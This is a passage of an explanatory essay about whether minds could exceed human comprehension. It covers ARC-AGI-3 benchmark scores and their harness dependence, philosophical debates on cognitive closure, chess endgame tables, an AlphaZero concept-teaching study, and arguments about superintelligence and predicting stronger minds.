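### Games without instructions

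All of these networks are small by current standards. The best-known test of how the largest ones learn something new is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the objects do and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. People with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, but the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

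On each level, the foundation compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. It divides the person's number by the AI's and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. The AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person.

A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that an AI solved every level with about 26% more actions than the standard, or that it matched the standard on levels that carry about 63% of the weight and failed the others. Most people would not score 100% either. Someone who needed 15 actions where the standard was 10 would score 44%.

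Results improved very quickly over the next six months, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

| Model | Official or standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | |
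| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI reported the 38.3% itself, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had been puzzled that a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model lost its reasoning after every action in the official harness. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off.

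Both results for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the other harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, Astra scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

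In these games, better memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. Kirsch and colleagues had found something similar in much smaller networks, where the amount of information a network could carry from one example to the next limited its learning more than the number of weights did. The human players had their ordinary memory throughout, so the 99.9% result is arguably the fairer comparison with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

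A harness can also supply reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do. With a harness written by hand for familiar games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but accepts general settings available to every customer.

Some of the improvement may still come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and it did worse when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra also came out after the format was public, so practice may have raised its score too.

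Even so, Astra's play is relevant to Goertzel's principle because it suggests that a limited learner can develop at least some of its match with an environment after entering it. According to ARC Prize, Astra built compact models of unfamiliar games, wrote their rules in logical form and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

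### What a test built for humans can show

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games suit that definition because they rely only on what it calls core knowledge, the basic assumptions about things like objects and space that people normally share, and because the designers used human players to set the difficulty. A machine that does well on the games has matched people in worlds where human biases help, while doing badly shows that it is less adaptable than people in at least one kind of world.

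That is some way from total generality. Dubey's experiment with the disguised video game suggests that the same people would do much worse at games that went against their usual assumptions, and the test includes no such games. A machine that also learned to navigate 17-dimensional mazes, or recognised scrambled pictures immediately, would score no higher.

Researchers can instead generate the worlds without considering what humans find easy. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated universal intelligence by testing simple agents in worlds generated by random programs. The result depends on the programming language, and many short programs produce dull worlds, but the test doesn't favour any particular species.

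Neither kind of test quite suits the fourth reading, which is about patterns in the actual universe. A better test would use data whose answers come from observation, so the testers wouldn't need to see the pattern themselves. For photographs of the retina, for example, the answers can be taken from patients' records. But if every system did no better than chance, the testers couldn't tell whether the data had no pattern or all the systems had missed it.

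## What a mind beyond human comprehension would be like

A mind is beyond human comprehension only if people couldn't follow its thoughts even when those thoughts were laid out for them. A mind that detects patterns people miss doesn't necessarily meet this standard. Dogs smell things that humans can't, but that doesn't make dogs incomprehensible. A mind's thoughts could be impossible for people to follow in at least four ways.

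1. Its thoughts could be too long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to study Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². They proved that if someone colours every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, at least one triple will be all one colour. The proof filled 200 terabytes. A person reading 20 characters a second without a break would need more than 300,000 years to finish it.
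2. Its thoughts could come too fast. A mind that worked like a human one but ran a million times faster would get more than 11 days of thinking done in a second. Someone could study a slowed-down recording, but 80 years of study would cover only 42 minutes of the mind's life.
3. It could use concepts that humans can't form. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a community of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, however long they tried, and he suggested that other beings might stand to us as we stand to them.
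4. Its experience and aims could be alien. Nagel also argued that people could learn everything about a bat's sonar without learning what it is like to be a bat. A mind that could split into a thousand copies for an afternoon and then merge their memories might have aims to which our ideas of survival and selfishness hardly apply.

Humans can't follow reasoning that is too long or too fast because they lack the time and memory. Each step of the 200-terabyte proof is simple, and a reader who lived long enough could check them all. But more time wouldn't help with a concept that humans can't form, and philosophers have argued mostly about whether any such concepts exist.

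### The case for closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" for this condition. By his definition, a mind is closed to some property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find three requirements in his account:

- The obstacle must lie in the mind. Nobody can see past the edge of the visible universe, but that would be true of any observer, so it isn't closure.
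- The obstacle must be one of principle. A question that people never answer for lack of money or interest doesn't count.
- The failure must be complete, so that the mind can't produce a true theory of the property at all.

The 1,024-bit seed of a good pseudorandom generator fails the first requirement, because any physical mind that doesn't already have the seed appears unable to find it.

McGinn's main example is how consciousness arises from the brain. He thinks this has a natural explanation that humans can't understand, much as a dog can't understand the properties of electrons. He thinks this is because people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. This method explains water as a combination of molecules, but he argues that it can't explain an experience as a combination of brain cells.

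Jerry Fodor's argument applies to every mind, not just the human one. A finite mind has some built-in structure, which limits what it can represent. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that he dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as "just incoherent". If he is right, one physical mind may be able to think thoughts that another can't, and in that case no single mind could meet the fourth reading. But the fact that a mind has limits doesn't mean another mind could exceed them, since all minds might have the same limits.

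Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they can't. He calls it a "truism" that some things will remain mysteries to an evolved brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the evolutionary reasoning in more detail in a 1997 book. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection tends to reduce waste. Our ancestors could have children without understanding the universe, so brains able to understand it would have wasted energy.

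Because our minds evolved to help us survive, we have no guarantee of understanding everything. But this doesn't show that anything in particular is closed to us, since we understand general relativity even though our ancestors didn't need it. A creature can also survive by understanding only the parts of the world that affect its survival, such as food and predators, so evolution doesn't establish the claim, made by some philosophers, that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible to them.

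Wolpert (2022) makes the most radical version of the case in an essay called *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* A paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in ponds, has no concept of a question, and Wolpert thinks we may lack concepts just as basic. He considers human language "horribly limited" and suspects that mathematics has the same limits, since people also write it as strings of symbols. Perhaps such strings seem enough to describe the world only because we can't conceive of the parts they leave out. He suggests that we could learn more by asking our successors, if they turn out to have abilities that we lack.

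Nagel's and Wolpert's comparisons illustrate that a mind closed to some concepts may not notice, just as the paramecium isn't puzzled by what it can't understand. So the fact that we can't name a concept we lack is no evidence that we have them all. But neither comparison gives any evidence that there is a level above ours.

Unlike paramecia, people can write things down, which also weakens Wolpert's point about symbols. A string of symbols can encode any program, and therefore any computable pattern. If physics is computable, then someone with enough paper could write down a program for whatever pattern a greater mind found in the world. So strings of symbols are a narrow medium only if the world contains something no program can capture, or if having the right string is not the same as understanding it.

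### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained.

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. People can create new explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, and they can invent new concepts and languages whenever the old ones are inadequate.
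3. A person who lacks the memory or speed to handle an explanation can add more, with paper or computers.
4. So other minds can exceed ours only in speed and memory, and anything that they could explain, we could too.

He also argues that believing in a part of reality that cannot be explained is no better than believing in the supernatural. If such a part existed and affected the part we live in, our explanations here would fail too.

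This second argument doesn't refute McGinn's view, because he believes that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation and that a differently built mind might find it. The main argument depends on step 2, and nobody has proved that guessing and criticism can reach every explanation. A mind that could state any explanation might not be able to come up with it, just as a machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn every pattern. If the mind chose its guesses badly, it might not find the explanation before the stars burned out.

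The claim that nothing explicable is closed to us also depends on what "explicable" means. The claim is trivially true if the word means "explicable to people". If it means "explicable to some possible mind", McGinn denies the claim, and Deutsch needs an argument for it.

He does have a good challenge for his opponents. If a greater mind tried to teach us its theory in small steps, defining each new concept using earlier ones, they would have to explain which step we would fail at and why a smaller step wouldn't help. Nobody has pointed to a definition that humans can't learn. Nagel's nine-year-olds would get stuck somewhere on the way to general relativity, but we only know that because we already understand it.

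In a 2012 essay, Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible because computers are universal. He thought researchers had made no progress because they lacked a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. Goertzel replied the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible but thought the obstacles were more ordinary: weak computers, little funding, and the difficulty of making many different components work together as one mind.

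Goertzel's reply is about how to build a mind, so it doesn't settle whether people are universal explainers. But it fits his wider view that real intelligence is always about what a system can do with limited resources. On that view, "only in speed and memory" is a strange phrase, because two minds might be able to reach the same explanations in principle, while one takes an afternoon to reach an explanation that would take the other longer than the age of the universe.

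### Tools, culture and other minds

Vlerick and Boudry have a different answer to McGinn. They distinguish having a true theory from being able to grasp it. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges a hypercube has, and what its shadow looks like in three dimensions, yet they may be unable to picture one. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, the mathematicians can represent the hypercube but are psychologically closed to it. (They later changed the second term to "imaginative closure".)

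McGinn argues that people can't produce a true theory of consciousness, and his evidence is that they find the subject bewildering. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this bears only on whether people could grasp such a theory. People might discover the correct theory, test it and use it, and still find it bewildering.

Quantum mechanics is arguably such a case already. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but physicists find it hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues use it to pose a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky. If people count as cognitively closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with excellent science and is less alarming than it sounded. Otherwise, bewilderment is poor evidence of closure.

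Boudry and colleagues add that these philosophers tend to imagine a single brain working without help. Human eyes can't see X-rays, but film can record them as visible images, and other tools extend thinking in a similar way. Nobody can model the Earth's climate in their head, so scientists use equations and computers. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Since people can keep combining such aids in new ways, Boudry and colleagues expect that science is more likely to slow down, as each advance requires more resources than the last, than to reach a limit it can't pass.

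They conclude that anyone who claims something is closed to us should have to show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to it. That is too much to ask, because no one could survey all the combinations, even if they were right about closure. The demand is fair only against someone who, like McGinn, claims to know which questions are closed.

Separating theories from people's grasp of them also has a drawback. Suppose a network of computers and specialists held the true theory of consciousness, and no person in it could follow more than a small part. Human science would have succeeded, but the theory would still be beyond human comprehension in the sense most people mean.

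### Running a program and understanding it

If minds are computable, a person with enough paper could run the program of a mind far greater than a human one, but might still not understand that mind.

The philosopher John Searle described a case in 1980 that shows why this doesn't follow. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules are so good that the replies read like a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word. Philosophers still dispute whether the person, rules and paper together understand Chinese, but that doesn't matter here, because the person still wouldn't understand it.

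Understanding how something works normally gives people abilities that merely following the steps doesn't. Someone who understands why a bridge stands up can usually tell which parts could be removed, and can apply the same idea to a different bridge, without calculating everything again. Wolfram similarly argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that brains are bad at working through a computationally irreducible process, because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. They succeed by finding "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let them jump ahead to an answer, and our concepts are names for these regularities.

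Chess endgame tables are a good test because they give a complete answer that anyone can look up. A program makes a table by starting with every checkmate position and working backwards. It marks the positions from which one side can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on until there are none left to mark. In 2012 researchers in Moscow completed a table for every position with up to seven pieces, which took up about 140 terabytes. Some of its forced wins are more than 500 moves long.

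A person who consults the table can play one of these wins perfectly without understanding it. For hundreds of moves, the pieces seem to wander without purpose. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would play such endings no better than someone who had just learned the rules. Yet the program that produces the table is short, and any competent programmer can understand all of it. By Goertzel's definition, that program is a pattern in the table with an intensity very close to 1. So a person can completely understand the pattern behind some data and still have no idea why a particular move in it was made.

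The table may contain concepts that humans can't form, or the long wins may have no explanation shorter than the calculation. In the second case, a greater mind would also have to calculate the moves or look them up. We can't tell from the table's existence which is true.

Experts can sometimes learn from a table. In the late 1970s, the programmer Ken Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook, with Thompson's table playing the rook's side. Most players considered this ending easy. The position could be won in 31 moves and Browne was allowed 50, but he failed. After studying how the table played, he tried again and won on the 50th move.

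Mathematicians can now have a computer certify a proof before any of them has worked through it. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in full detail, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. In January 2026 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a Lean proof that settled a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about factorials. People still have to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

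A mathematician with a checked proof knows that the theorem is true, but she may not know why, or what else she could prove by the same method. A greater mind could therefore tell us truths that we could verify and use long before we understood them, if we ever did. A proof is still easier to learn from than an endgame table, because it consists of reasons, and mathematicians can look for a shorter argument.

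### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays far better than they do. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its neural network's internal activity for directions that corresponded to a plan of play. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and could also help another AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves.

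Four grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, with no explanation. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
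| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and then moved the bishop back. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position so much that White could later sacrifice the queen, even though moving the bishop twice seems to waste time. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, and found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept in the first test and two of four in the last.

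Players sometimes failed to learn a concept. One concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before the training but failed one afterwards. In the last test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

These are small numbers. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the puzzles in the two tests may not have been equally difficult.

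Even if the improvement is real, the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers deliberately selected concepts that seemed teachable. But it is evidence against assuming that whatever makes a machine superhuman must be incomprehensible. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in which considerations it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, and AlphaZero departs from them more readily. That is a difference in inductive bias, which people can correct once someone shows it to them, so it is a much smaller gap than lacking the concept of a question.

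### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

All this assumes that a mind could be generally greater than ours. Pinker, who argued in 1997 that the human mind has limits, doubts this too. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, contains a statement of Pinker's view and Aaronson's reply.

Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, but he compares the resulting score to an overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but that correlation doesn't help an engineer build either, and extrapolating the rating upwards doesn't describe a supercar that could exist. He thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower". Anyone can imagine Superman, who flies and sees through walls. Real machines can fly or detect X-rays, but they work in unrelated ways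 and don't have more of any single thing called superpower.

Aaronson replies that Pinker has mixed up two questions: whether an idea is coherent, meaning that we could recognise an example of it, and whether physics allows such an example. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but presumably impossible. Aaronson proposes a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, and he sees no reason why physics would forbid it. The width of the birth canal and the supply of food restricted the size of the human brain, and the brain didn't evolve for algebraic number theory, so it would be surprising if it were close to the limit of what physics allows.

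His best argument is about computers. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have mocked the idea of a device that played music, kept a calendar, ordered food and did difficult sums, because these abilities seem to have nothing in common. But one machine turned out to be able to do them all. So even if a list of abilities looks like a jumble, a single mechanism might still supply them all.

Pinker is still right that this doesn't show such a mechanism exists for insight. In a later reply, he points out that technologies can be possible and never arrive, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s. Aaronson agrees that whether superintelligence will arrive is a question about technology and biology, which logic and physics alone can't answer.

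The mind in Aaronson's example might also be comprehensible to us. Von Neumann's colleagues couldn't match him, but they could understand his papers. We can't tell from the comparison whether a mind twice as far from the average as von Neumann's would write papers that take us a lifetime to understand or papers that mean nothing to us.

### Sketches of larger minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that a superhuman mind might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

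To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a teacup knocked off a table would take over an hour to reach the floor. For a mind a million times faster than ours, a message travelling at the speed of light would take 18 hours of the mind's own time to reach the other side of the Earth. A very fast mind would therefore have to be compact or tolerate long delays in communication between its parts.

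Companies and scientific communities already do things that none of their members could do alone, and collective superintelligence would extend this ability. Quality superintelligence is much more speculative. Bostrom supports it mainly by comparing humans with other animals, whose difficulty with language and long-term planning isn't just due to slowness. The comparison makes a further step beyond human intelligence plausible, but we can't infer from it what that step would consist of.

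Wolfram asks what would change if a brain kept its basic design but had many more neurons. The human brain has about 100 billion. Cats have far fewer, and they have no language with grammar. Human languages have about 30,000 common words each, and he expects that a bigger brain could handle many more concepts. Artificial neural networks can already have millions of concept-like clusters of activity, most of which have no name in any human language.

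A larger brain with a bigger vocabulary could express in one word what takes us a phrase. Its language would be quicker but more rigid, like technical jargon, and would take longer to learn. With more working memory, it could follow sentences nested too deeply for us and control machines with more moving parts. People learned to fly helicopters, but according to Wolfram they couldn't manage quadcopters until computers took over most of the work.

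Wolfram also expects a bigger brain to think more abstractly. Most people find it easier to think about doing something to an object than about doing something to an action, such as repeating it. Programmers go further and write functions that operate on other functions, and Wolfram has found that people usually take months or years to get used to each new level of abstraction. A bigger brain might move through these levels routinely. Talking with it might be like being a dog that hears a discussion of philosophy and catches an occasional "sit" or "fetch", though Wolfram thinks the mind could probably give us a rough version simple enough to follow.

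More neurons wouldn't necessarily change what a mind is like from the inside. Wolfram thinks we have a single stream of experience because a brain has to turn a lot of information into one decision at a time, since an animal can't walk in two directions at once. A mind with a different design might have several streams that branch and merge, which he calls a "graph of consciousness".

There is a solid argument that computational irreducibility and the physical limits on computing apply to every mind, so a bigger brain would find more regularities but would always encounter things it could not predict. Wolfram extrapolates the effects on language and abstraction from animals, software and his own experience, and he presents many of them as guesses. His most speculative claims concern the ruliad, his term for the combined result of all possible computations. He pictures each mind as occupying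 a region of it, with greater minds occupying larger regions. He thinks a mind that occupied the whole ruliad would no longer be a mind like ours, because it would have no individual point of view.

That would be an odd candidate for a totally general intelligence. It would contain the right answer to every question that a program can answer, but also every wrong answer, and nothing in it would show which answer was right.

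Goertzel's "mindplex", introduced in 2003, combines Bostrom's collective with Wolfram's several streams. It is a mind made up of other minds, each with its own awareness and aims, and the whole also has an awareness of its own. An ordinary company isn't a mindplex, because no one supposes that the company itself feels or notices anything. Goertzel thinks people whose brains were closely linked to one another and to AI systems might form one. A member might then understand her own thoughts but not those of the larger mind, just as a brain cell doesn't understand the brain's thoughts. This is speculation, and it faces a practical problem. Wolfram argues that two brains have different internal patterns, so they can communicate reliably only by first putting thoughts into a shared form such as words. If so, linking brains directly might produce mostly noise.

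In a 2016 essay, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan charts possible minds by their similarity to humans and their capacity for consciousness. Humans are high on both axes, and a brick is low on both. He calls beings that are very unlike us but highly conscious "conscious exotica".

We judge whether an animal is conscious by observing its behavior and interacting with it. An octopus is strange, but it explores, avoids harm and solves puzzles, so we can tell that it has aims. Some beings might be so strange that nobody could find any purpose in what they did. Shanahan, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, rejects the idea that such beings might still be conscious in a way forever hidden from us, because he thinks talk of consciousness has meaning only where there could be some public way to apply it. Someone who agrees with Nagel about bats will think there is a fact about what it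 is like to be such a creature, whether or not anyone could discover it. This disagreement is about what consciousness is, so describing more kinds of mind won't resolve it.

### Predicting a mind stronger than one's own

In the 1960s, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had trouble writing a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence. A writer can give such a character a high IQ and an impressive vocabulary, but can't know what the character would do without being that intelligent too. Vinge later argued that, for the same reason, people can't foresee what will happen after superhuman minds arrive.

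Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, uses chess to explain what we can and can't predict about a mind smarter than our own. An amateur can't always predict a grandmaster's next move, because if he could, he could play as well as the grandmaster by making the moves he predicted. But he can predict that the grandmaster will beat him.

Chess ratings make this prediction precise. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

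1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.99 per game. Suppose the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, which is generous, and that a game lasts 40 moves. The chance of guessing them all is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The weaker player can be almost certain of losing but has practically no chance of predicting the moves that lead to the loss.

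A mind beyond human comprehension could still be predictable in some ways. Anyone who knew its goals could expect it to achieve them more often than a weaker mind would, even without understanding how.

The prediction that a stronger mind will succeed fails if success isn't possible. No amount of intelligence will win a game of noughts and crosses against a careful child, or save a lost chess position against an opponent who has the endgame tablebase. To make the prediction, we need to know which outcomes are possible, and a stronger mind may know of possibilities that we don't.

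Most of all, the prediction depends on knowing the aim, which in chess is set by the rules. In a variant called losing chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. A spectator who mistook it for ordinary chess would think the stronger player's best moves were blunders and bet on the weaker player.
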